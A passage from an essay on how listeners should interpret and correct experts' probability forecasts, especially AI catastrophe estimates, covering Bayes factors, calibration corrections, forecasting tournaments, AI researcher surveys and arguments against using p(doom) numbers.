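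Roussos looks for a method that people who aren't ideal reasoners could use. Full Bayesian updating is laborious and requires opinions on topics the listener has never thought about. In Roussos's example, a Londoner opens a weather app and is astonished to see a 30% chance of a hurricane. The Londoner had no opinion about hurricanes in London, let alone about how likely the app was to show 30%. Even if they had a prior, Roussos doesn't see why such an ignorant opinion should affect the answer.

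Roussos treats the expert's number as an outside constraint on the listener's other beliefs. The Londoner sets their credence in a hurricane to 30% and then adjusts their other beliefs to fit. Suppose the app gives a 60% chance of rain, and the listener thinks they will be late for work 40% of the time if it rains and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Their new probability of being late is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%, or 28%.

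The method also handles conditional forecasts. In another of Roussos's examples, a doctor tells a patient, Eva, that women with a certain mutation have a 23% risk of ovarian cancer. Eva adopts that figure for the case in which she has the mutation, but keeps her own estimate of 1 in 1,000 that she has it, since the doctor didn't say how likely that is. Her estimate of her overall risk hardly changes from 4%.

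AI researchers often make conditional forecasts. If an expert gives catastrophe a 50% chance provided that people build superintelligence without better alignment, and a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that they will do so within ten years, this scenario adds 5 percentage points to the listener's credence in catastrophe. The listener has accepted the expert's number in full, but someone who missed the condition would think the listener had discounted it by 90%.

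Roussos admits that the method cannot resolve disagreement between experts. A listener who defers first to an expert who says 10% and then to one who says 95% ends up at 95%, but would end up at 10% if they heard the experts in the opposite order.

### Unpacking the expert's number

Someone who takes an expert's number whole accepts the expert's starting point along with the evidence, but may want only the evidence. For instance, an investor might trust an accountant to judge what a company's books show, yet have a better idea than the accountant of how such companies usually do.

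Odds make it easy to separate the expert's starting belief from the evidence. Suppose the expert started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and is now at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The expert's odds have risen by a factor of 11. That factor, known as a Bayes factor or likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence points towards catastrophe, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Listeners who trust the expert's reading of the evidence can multiply their own odds by 11.

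| Listener's starting credence | Starting odds | Odds after multiplying by 11 | New credence | Share of the expert's 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 11 to 999 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | 11 to 199 | 5.2% | 52% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 11 to 99 | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 11 to 19 | 37% | 367% |

All four listeners accept the same evidence, but no single percentage discount describes what they do with the forecast. Halving it is about right for the listener who started near 1 in 210. The listener who started at 1% adopts the expert's 10% exactly, because the expert also started at 1%. Deference is therefore the special case of unpacking in which the listener and the expert start from the same probability. The listener who started at 5% should end up above 10%, and settling between 5% and 10% overlooks the possibility that the expert started out more sceptical.

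Unpacking an expert's number is difficult because people who publish a p(doom) almost never publish the credence they held before they looked into the subject, and many of them may never have had one. How far a listener should update depends heavily on that earlier credence. A listener at 1% who hears 10% should move to about 53% if the expert started at 0.1%, and should stay at 1% if the expert started at 10%. If the expert started at 50%, the listener should fall to 0.11%, because what the expert learned lowered their estimate.

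One remedy is to ask experts how strong their evidence is. Roussos points out that experts do report Bayes factors as well as probabilities, and forensic scientists often put the strength of their evidence in that form. An AI researcher could say what they thought before they entered the field and what changed their mind. Their view might have changed little, since people who were already worried about AI are more likely to take jobs studying its dangers. For an expert who has gone from 5% to 10%, the Bayes factor is only 2.1.

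A listener who can't ask the expert for their starting point can still work with a range. Suppose it seems clear that the expert started somewhere between 1% and 5%, so that the factor lies between 2.1 and 11. A listener who started at 5% should then end up between 10% and 37%, and should take the precaution with the 2% threshold. One who started at 0.1% should end up between 0.2% and 1.1%, and should decline it. The expert's exact starting point would affect either listener's decision only if the precaution's threshold fell inside that listener's range.

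A subtler objection comes from courtrooms, where a forensic expert may tell jurors how strongly a fingerprint or DNA sample supports the prosecution. Some forensic scientists recommend that jurors multiply their prior odds by the expert's likelihood ratio. The statisticians Lund and Iyer (2022) call this the hybrid approach and argue that it departs from Bayesian reasoning, because the factor in Bayes' rule has to be the juror's own. If the expert reports a likelihood ratio of 11, for example, the juror's factor should be based on how likely this expert was to report 11 if the defendant is guilty and if the defendant is innocent. Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations of Forensic Expert Opinions*, trace a general framework for treating an expert's report this way to Morris.

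They are right about the theory. Someone who multiplies by the expert's factor is deferring to the expert's judgment of the evidence, and that deference needs justifying just as adopting the whole number does. A listener who thinks AI researchers overrate their evidence might replace the 11 with 4, which takes a 1% prior to 3.9%. This discount may be reasonable, but it applies to the strength of the evidence instead of the probability. It also never moves anyone below their starting point. A listener with a 5% prior who cuts the factor to 4 still rises to about 17%, whereas halving the forecast would leave them at 5%.

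Unpacking can also count the same evidence twice. Many people who put the risk at 5% do so because they have read the arguments that persuaded the expert, and multiplying 5% by the full factor of 11 would use those arguments again. To avoid this, they have to start from what they believed before reading the arguments, or multiply only by the part of the factor that comes from evidence they haven't seen, which is hard for an outsider to estimate. This is probably the most serious difficulty with unpacking for well-informed listeners, though someone who has never thought about the subject doesn't face it.

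### What people do with advice

Psychologists have measured how people respond to advice on questions that have known answers. In a typical experiment, participants estimate a quantity such as the date of a historical event, see someone else's estimate, and may then revise their own. The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the gap between the two estimates that they close. Someone who first says 1880, sees 1910, and then changes their answer to 1889 has given the advice a weight of 30%.

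Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported in 2000 that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, which they called egocentric discounting. They also found that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. A 2022 meta-analysis by Phoebe Bailey and colleagues put the average weight of advice at just under 40%. That weight measures how far participants moved from their own first answer towards the advice, so it is closer to the weight in Genest and Schervish's formula than to a flat discount.

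The average weight people give to advice is misleading about individuals. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in 2009 that people more often choose one estimate, their own or the advisor's, than combine the two. If 60 participants in 100 ignore the advice and 40 adopt it, the average weight is 40%, although nobody moved 40% of the way toward the advisor's estimate.

Choosing one person's estimate over another's loses accuracy because two people's errors often lie on opposite sides of the truth. If the right date is 1900, estimates of 1880 and 1910 are off by 20 and 10 years, but their average is off by only 5. Soll and Larrick found that most of their participants would have done better by always averaging. Averaging can be more accurate than what people usually do, even though a perfect Bayesian would not do it.

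These experiments don't settle how far people should trust experts about extinction. The advisors were often no better informed than the participants. An estimated date can also be too early or too late by a similar amount, whereas a probability close to zero can be far too low but only slightly too high. According to *Authority or Autonomy?*, commentators commonly treat the public's unwillingness to defer to experts as a serious pathology. Whether it is one depends on when people should defer, as well as how often they do.

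## The view that a correction must be learned from past errors

Listeners who defer to an expert, or who try to work out what lies behind the expert's number, have to judge how good the expert's evidence is. A track record lets them skip that judgment. If the events an expert forecast have happened half as often as the expert said they would, halving the next forecast is an ordinary correction, and listeners don't need to know why the expert overstates.

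The record has to be long, though. Suppose an expert is perfectly calibrated and has given 20 events a 10% chance each. On average two will happen, but there is a 39% chance that at most one will, and a listener who then halved the expert's next forecast would be correcting for luck. With 200 such events, there is only about a 1% chance that half the expected number or fewer will happen.

### Learning one expert's habits

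Experts who forecast a quantity often give a low, a central and a high number. They think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the low number, a 5% chance of exceeding the high one, and an equal chance of falling above or below the central one. If an expert is calibrated, the truth falls between the low and high numbers 90% of the time. For many people it falls there only 40% to 60% of the time, because their ranges are too narrow.

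Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, correct forecasts with three multipliers for each expert, which rescale the central estimate, the distance down to the low estimate, and the distance up to the high estimate. They begin with almost no assumptions about the multipliers' values, then apply Bayes' rule to the expert's past forecasts and the true values. Multipliers that would have made the past forecasts fit the outcomes become more probable.

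Clemen and Lichtendahl's data come from a study of the danger that space debris poses to crewed spacecraft. Seven experts estimated how many radar-tracked objects went into orbit in each of 26 years, starting in the early 1960s. For a calibrated expert, two or three of the 26 true values should have fallen outside the range between the expert's low and high numbers. For Expert 3, 18 did. Clemen and Lichtendahl estimated that Expert 3's central numbers were about 2.5 times too high, and that the low number should be about twice as far from the central number and the high number nearly eight times as far. They then corrected Expert 3's forecast for the following year. The table adds a flat halving for comparison.

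| Forecast of objects put into orbit | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 3's own numbers | 572 | 712 | 865 |
| The same numbers halved | 286 | 356 | 433 |
| Corrected from Expert 3's record | 2 | 335 | 1,490 |
| Corrected from all seven experts' records | 0 | 374 | 1,418 |

Halving Expert 3's numbers gets the middle of the range nearly right but the top badly wrong. Suppose extra shielding matters only if more than 1,000 objects go up, and is worth buying if the chance of that is at least 5%. Expert 3 and the person who halves Expert 3's numbers would both skip the shielding, because they put the chance below 5%. Either corrected forecast puts it above 5%, so the shielding is worth buying.

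Catastrophe usually sits at the far end of a forecaster's range. For example, an expert's 10% might come from a bell-shaped forecast of how fast AI will improve, with catastrophe following if the speed passes a certain limit. If this expert's ranges have always been half as wide as they should be, doubling the width raises the 10% to about 26%. The same correction would lower a 90% forecast to about 74%. So correcting for narrow ranges moves a probability towards 50%, while a flat discount always moves it towards zero.

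Shlyakhter's 1994 model is closer to a flat percentage. It uses past data to estimate one *inflation factor*, which widens every expert's range by the same proportion. With a factor of 3, a range of 400 to 500 would become 300 to 600. Clemen and Lichtendahl object to treating all experts alike, but their preferred version of their model assumes that each expert's multipliers come from a common population, so the records of the other six help to correct the seventh.

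This version can also correct a newcomer with no record. If a new space-debris expert gave a central estimate of 450 and a range of 400 to 500, the model would change the estimate to 417 and the range to 38 to 1,202. The central estimate drops by only 7%, while the range becomes almost twelve times as wide. The model also gives a 38% chance that the newcomer's central estimates run too low. Most people are in the same position with an AI researcher whose forecasts nobody has scored, and they would mainly learn from the records of the researcher's colleagues how much to widen the range.

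The method assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the listener has no advance reason to expect the errors on a new question to differ from those on the old ones. This is plausible for a forecast of objects launched in year 27, after 26 years of forecasts on the same question. The method also assumes that experts don't inflate their numbers in response, though the commenter who deferred at a discount worried that they would. The statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971 that if experts suspect a listener of tempering their judgments, both may be "on the escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl say they have no strong answer to Savage, though they believe most experts would prefer to be calibrated. A listener who keeps re-estimating the multipliers will eventually notice if an expert starts to exaggerate, but only if outcomes keep arriving.

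### Uplifts for public projects

Governments use the simplest version of a learned correction. The British Treasury tells civil servants to add a percentage to early estimates of a project's cost, because planners tend to be optimistic. The percentages draw on the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of 50 large public projects. For capital costs, the starting increase is 24% for standard buildings, 44% for standard civil engineering such as ordinary roads, 66% for non-standard civil engineering and 200% for equipment and development projects. Officials may reduce the increase as they show that they have dealt with the risks behind it. If planners estimate that a tunnel of unusual design will cost £100 million, the first appraisal would use a figure of up to £166 million.

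Each uplift is a flat percentage that people can apply without examining the planners' reasoning. It is defensible because it comes from finished projects and because the Treasury sets a different one for each type of project. Someone who simply believed that planners are optimistic would not know whether to add 24% or 200%.

An average overrun hides the extreme cases. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in 2011 that 1,471 information technology projects had overrun their budgets by 27% on average, but about one in six had overrun by 200% on average. Taken together, the other five in six must therefore have come in slightly under budget. A 27% uplift would have been too large for most of these projects and far too small for the one in six with extreme overruns. A planner who could survive a 27% overrun but not a 200% one needs to know how often extreme overruns occur, which the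 average doesn't show.

### Testing a shrink towards zero

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, November 2026) tested several mechanical corrections to probabilities from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model with access to web search. The 1,587 test questions came from ForecastBench, a collection of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets, which released them between May and July 2026. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as a question about the opposite outcome or a stricter version of the same event.

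Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| What Yuan and colleagues did to the forecasts | Brier score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1517 | |
| Shrank them towards zero | 0.1498 | −1.2% |
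| Shrank them towards the mean of the related questions | 0.1503 | −0.9% |
| The same, with a separate weight for each question | 0.1492 | −1.6% |
| The same as the −0.9% version, but on the logarithm of the odds | 0.1552 | +2.3% |
| Averaged ten runs of the forecaster | 0.1417 | −6.6% |
| Passed them to a model trained to reconcile related forecasts | 0.1375 | −9.3% |

They concluded that shrinking towards the group mean brought no meaningful gain and that the other versions did about as well. Stretching the forecasts away from 50% made them 1.7% worse.

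The shrink towards zero is the closest thing in the study to a flat discount, since it multiplies every forecast by the same number. One of the study's measures of inconsistency has to fall in exact proportion to the forecasts, and it fell by 4.9%, so that number was about 0.95. Yuan and colleagues didn't test halving the forecasts, but its effect on accuracy can be estimated with the Brier score, where lower is better. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% expects a score of 0.16, and one who halves it to 40% expects 0.32. If an event has a 10% chance, saying 10% gives an expected score of 0.09 and saying 5% gives 0.0925. Halving greatly worsens the score for likely events but barely changes it for unlikely ones, so a long record of small probabilities may still not be enough to tell whether the right multiplier is one half or one.

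The study is also weaker evidence about learned corrections than its table suggests. Yuan and colleagues set the amount of shrinkage by asking GPT-5.1 each question ten times and measuring how much its answers varied. This removes random noise but not a habit of exaggerating, so a forecaster who says 10% all ten times would get no correction, even if the true probability were 2%.

The trained model in the bottom row is different because it learned from the outcomes of questions that had resolved before March 2026. It could also read the reasons GPT-5.1 gave for each forecast. When Yuan and colleagues removed them, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain came from examining why the forecaster had said 10%, which is closer to unpacking a forecast than to discounting it.

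### The 2022 tournament

The longest-running test of named groups of forecasters on both AI progress and extinction from AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accuracy in earlier short-range tournaments, spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Prizes rewarded both accuracy and written reasoning. The tournament defined "advanced AI" by four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. The median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060, and the median AI expert expected it in 2046.

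By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI. AI experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models reached on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts. Superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%. Across these four outcomes, the experts' average probability was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%.

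A listener in 2022 who had halved these forecasts of rapid progress would have been further from the truth every time. But four results are too few to justify multiplying AI forecasts by four now. The same leap in language models caused most of them, so they are not four independent mistakes.

The same people erred in the opposite direction on green technology, expecting too much of it. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Someone who had learned from the AI questions that experts are too cautious about technology would have adjusted these forecasts in the wrong direction. The Treasury's separate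 uplifts for roads and computer systems guard against the same mistake.

Individual forecasters in the tournament easily beat members of the public but failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation better than the typical individual's.

Some answers were also incoherent before anyone discounted them. In a follow-up survey that Hadshar reports, participants estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year. The median expert put it at 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later figure can't be lower. Halving the two numbers gives 8% and 5%, which are still inconsistent. A listener has to decide which answer to believe before correcting it, and a record of past errors doesn't help with that.

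### What surveys of AI researchers show

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote to 1,634 researchers who had papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. She asked them when machines would be able to do every task, and when they would be able to do every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task within about 45 years and every occupation within 122 years. AI Impacts later repeated both questions, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the answers.

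| Year of survey | Even chance that AI can do every task | Even chance that AI can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates for AI being able to do all tasks and all occupations should be close together. In 2023 they were 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made people think harder about obstacles.

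The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers for the year by which AI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of doing every task, and asked the other half for the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. Halving or doubling a researcher's timeline may therefore only reproduce the difference between the two question formats.

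Few surveys can be checked against results, but the AI Impacts surveys can, because they also asked about specific milestones. The writer Scott Alexander graded those answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, using results up to 2023. Six of the 2016 panel's dates had turned out too early and six too late. The 2022 panel did much worse. Nine milestones had arrived by 2023, all earlier than the panel expected, and it had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT reached five milestones three months after the 2022 survey closed, though the panel had expected them to take four to ten years. The panel also expected AI to master championship poker in 2027, although a program had beaten top players in 2019.

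Alexander suspects that researchers were reporting how hard a task felt, so they put a medium-sounding task five to ten years away in both 2016 and 2022. Over those six years, the expected date of the median milestone slipped by three years. The 2016 panel showed no bias in either direction, so a correction learned from it would have been zero. That correction would have failed on the 2022 panel because the field had sped up while the researchers' habits stayed the same.

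Even the 2016 panel's forecasts no longer look balanced on the hardest milestones. The panel expected AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in 2066, but AI was doing so by 2026. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do almost everything humans do by 2060, nearly the same date as in 2016.

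### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

Researchers might have learned from their mistakes by now, and there is some evidence that forecasters who watch the field closely have. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, who answered a survey about the year ahead. Three-quarters of them gave a greater than 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results, such as extinction, so they are a good group for testing whether worried people exaggerate.

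| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Professional cybersecurity challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Real software bugs fixed | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
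| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters' predictions of capability were close. Three results were clearly above their median forecast, if revenue counts, and one was below it. They overestimated progress on fixing software bugs, as did AI 2027, a detailed scenario of runaway AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

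A newer panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has collected forecasts from AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters since 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would take. The best model's result was 1.5 hours when the round opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the round closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

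Some forecasts are hard to score even when the question looks simple. In the late summer of 2025, 277 LEAP experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had given AI a 50% chance of solving a problem of this kind within 27 years. Several of the LEAP experts who gave low figures argued that the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award, made 2027 nearly impossible regardless of mathematical progress. Their low figures are partly forecasts about the prize process, which anyone scoring them has to separate from the forecast about AI.

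LEAP's long-range dates are harder to score. Panellists were asked when more than half the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of that before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it around 2050. These are forecasts of the panel's future opinion rather than of what AI will be able to do. The institute had already amended its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that it had confused these two kinds of forecast, treating a prediction of how many panellists would choose a scenario as the scenario's probability.

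People's ranges can be too narrow, which is a separate problem from errors that lean in one direction. In late 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in *You should forecast the future of AI*, invited readers to write down forecasts with their uncertainty. Carlini had noticed that people were very confident about AI's future and thought they would have been just as confident five years earlier. In 2025 Carlini analysed the answers and found that the ranges were too narrow, as Clemen and Lichtendahl had found with the space-debris experts. As with Expert 3, the remedy is to widen the range at both ends, whereas cutting every number by a fixed share would make it even narrower.

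### From benchmarks to extinction

Experts have thus underestimated progress in AI capabilities more often than they have overestimated it. Superforecasters, whom people might trust more because they have no stake in AI, gave lower forecasts than the experts and were less accurate. The overestimates, such as the one on the software benchmark, were small compared with the underestimates on the Olympiad and the cybersecurity challenges. Anyone using this record to correct a forecast such as "AI will be able to do this by 2030" would have to raise the probability.

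An expert's 10% for catastrophe within ten years differs from those forecasts because it depends not only on how capable AI becomes but also on whether such systems would turn against people and whether anyone could stop them. No benchmark score bears on how well the expert judges those last two questions, so the listener has good reason to expect different errors, and exchangeability fails. Epoch AI's own results show how much accuracy can vary within one survey. The same people who were nearly exact about mathematics problems missed AI companies' revenue by half and overestimated the public's concern about technology more than threefold. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025, which it did. Their errors about AI's effects on the world went in both directions.

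The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to get round this problem. If the people who were most accurate about the near future also shared a view of extinction, listeners would have a reason to adopt that view. But the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about any of the long-term risks it checked. So forecasters' track records are not yet a guide to whom to believe when they disagree about those risks. In the institute's later study of 22 forecasters, for example, worried experts put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and sceptics put it at 0.12%. Many more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, but those too mostly concern technology, climate and public health.

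The capability record can still affect a forecast of catastrophe indirectly. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts for the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's answer was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. If a listener accepts both figures, considers only those two scenarios for simplicity, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance, their credence in the catastrophe is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the listener then raises the chance of rapid progress to 60% because the experts have tended to underestimate AI, that credence becomes 6.8%.

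Past errors justify that change, and it nearly doubles the answer. We can't use them to correct the 2% and the 10%, because nobody can score those forecasts in time to use the result. A listener who thinks the experts exaggerate the danger of rapid progress might cut the 10% to 5% and arrive at 3.8%. The listener would have to justify that cut with an argument about how AI could kill people, because no series of past forecasts contains a reason for it.

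## The view that the number should not be used at all

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, so some critics conclude that governments should ignore such forecasts. Halving can correct a measurement that is too high. But if the expert's 10% doesn't measure anything, 5% doesn't either, and dividing by two only makes it look as though someone has checked the figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case against using the number in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or their own judgement, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

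Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the past accidents of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but in car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these is relevant to whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

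A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to how often large ones occur. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, and no comparable theory covers either. Some people forecast AI progress by estimating how much computation a human brain performs, but this relies on much shakier assumptions and doesn't address the risk of losing control of AI.

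That leaves the forecasters' judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

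Estimates differ widely, partly because people define disaster differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a June 2026 survey of 272 experts, who on average gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The institute asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity, while MIT also counted $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms.

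### Why good forecasters can't vouch for the number

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can hide large errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so it overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score, a judge would need about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score and about a hundred million under a logarithmic score. The judge would need so many because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and their expected scores on that event are almost equal.

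Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for underestimating the probability of something that then happens has no limit, and a forecaster who gave it 0% can never recover. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report the high end of their range. This is a good argument that published figures run high, but a listener can't use it to work out by how much.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask what people would think if someone with a superb record of forecasting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. The record would count for nothing, because the two subjects are too different. The thought experiment has less force against an expert who says 10%, because a few hundred comparable forecasts, if anyone had them, would show whether that number was reliable.

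There is some evidence that forecasting skill transfers poorly to AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, despite their success on geopolitics, again underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. This supports the argument about elections and aliens. It also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses the extinction numbers should prefer the superforecasters' estimates, which are much lower than the AI experts'.

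Hubinger's post in September 2026 prompted several shorter versions of the case. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that when an alignment lead says 10%, the public takes it as an expert estimate. During the pandemic, epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks, populations to study and well-tested biology to draw on, but AI researchers have nothing similar for extinction. Gold accepts that probabilities can help people compare and update their own beliefs, but thinks researchers should warn the public without stating one.

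Shendruk argues that pooling opinions doesn't help, because averaging many baseless numbers produces another baseless number. Averaging helps with historical dates because each person knows something about the period, but Shendruk claims that guesses about extinction aren't based on any such knowledge. This claim is harder to establish than the absence of statistics, because AI researchers do know things about how AI systems behave, even if they can't convert that knowledge into a probability.

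In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) points out that forecasters are usually held accountable by setting a deadline and waiting, which doesn't work if the forecast is that everyone will be dead. Harford adds that even an accurate number may not help. Planners at a mainframe manufacturer once forecast how much computing power the world would want, but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, someone who knew the chance of catastrophe was exactly 5% still wouldn't know which precautions would prevent it.

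### What people commit to when they refuse a number

One reply is that every policy implies some probability. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 2%, a government that rejects it because of the cost is acting as though the chance is below 2%, even if it refuses to discuss the number.

But a decision only shows which side of a threshold someone is on, and governments have other reasons for their choices. Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is legitimacy. They hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must first justify their estimates. They don't object to companies using the same forecasts for private decisions.

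The legitimacy argument may be enough to reject a halt to AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a policy raises it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader agreed, but asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

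A second reply is that not knowing is no reason to choose a low probability. Scott Alexander made this argument against the economist Tyler Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, not knowing what to expect would reassure nobody.

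Alexander agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that past cases don't settle the question. No major invention has ever killed everyone, which suggests a probability near 0%, but by Alexander's count, each more intelligent human species wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a probability near 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the lack of a good reference class that governments shouldn't act on the estimates. Alexander, whose own estimate was 33%, concludes that people have to think about AI itself and make a best guess.

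Alexander also says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Somebody could list a hundred things the starship might do, only one of which is to kill everyone, and conclude that the danger is 1%. Alexander rejects this in the same essay because it depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. The 50% figure has the same problem, since it depends on dividing them into doom and everything else. If the possibilities are that humanity flourishes, loses control of its future or dies out, the same reasoning gives extinction a probability of one third.

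### Replacing the number with a range

Perhaps the mistake is to express ignorance as a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference implies that blue is less likely than red, and the second implies that it is more likely, so no single probability for blue fits both. These people seem to be avoiding bets with unknown odds. They can represent what they know about blue as a range, from 0 to two thirds.

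The statistician Glenn Shafer developed a theory of evidence in 1976 that can produce such a range from a doubtful source. In this theory, a person distributes a total weight of 100% and can give some of it to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Weight given to "either it happens or it doesn't" represents not knowing which will happen.

Shafer's rule for an unreliable source has two steps. *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) gives the formula: multiply each of the source's weights by the degree of trust in it, then move everything that is left over to "don't know". For an expert who says 10% and a listener whose trust is one half, this gives:

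| Possibility | Weight in the expert's report | Weight after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10% | 5% |
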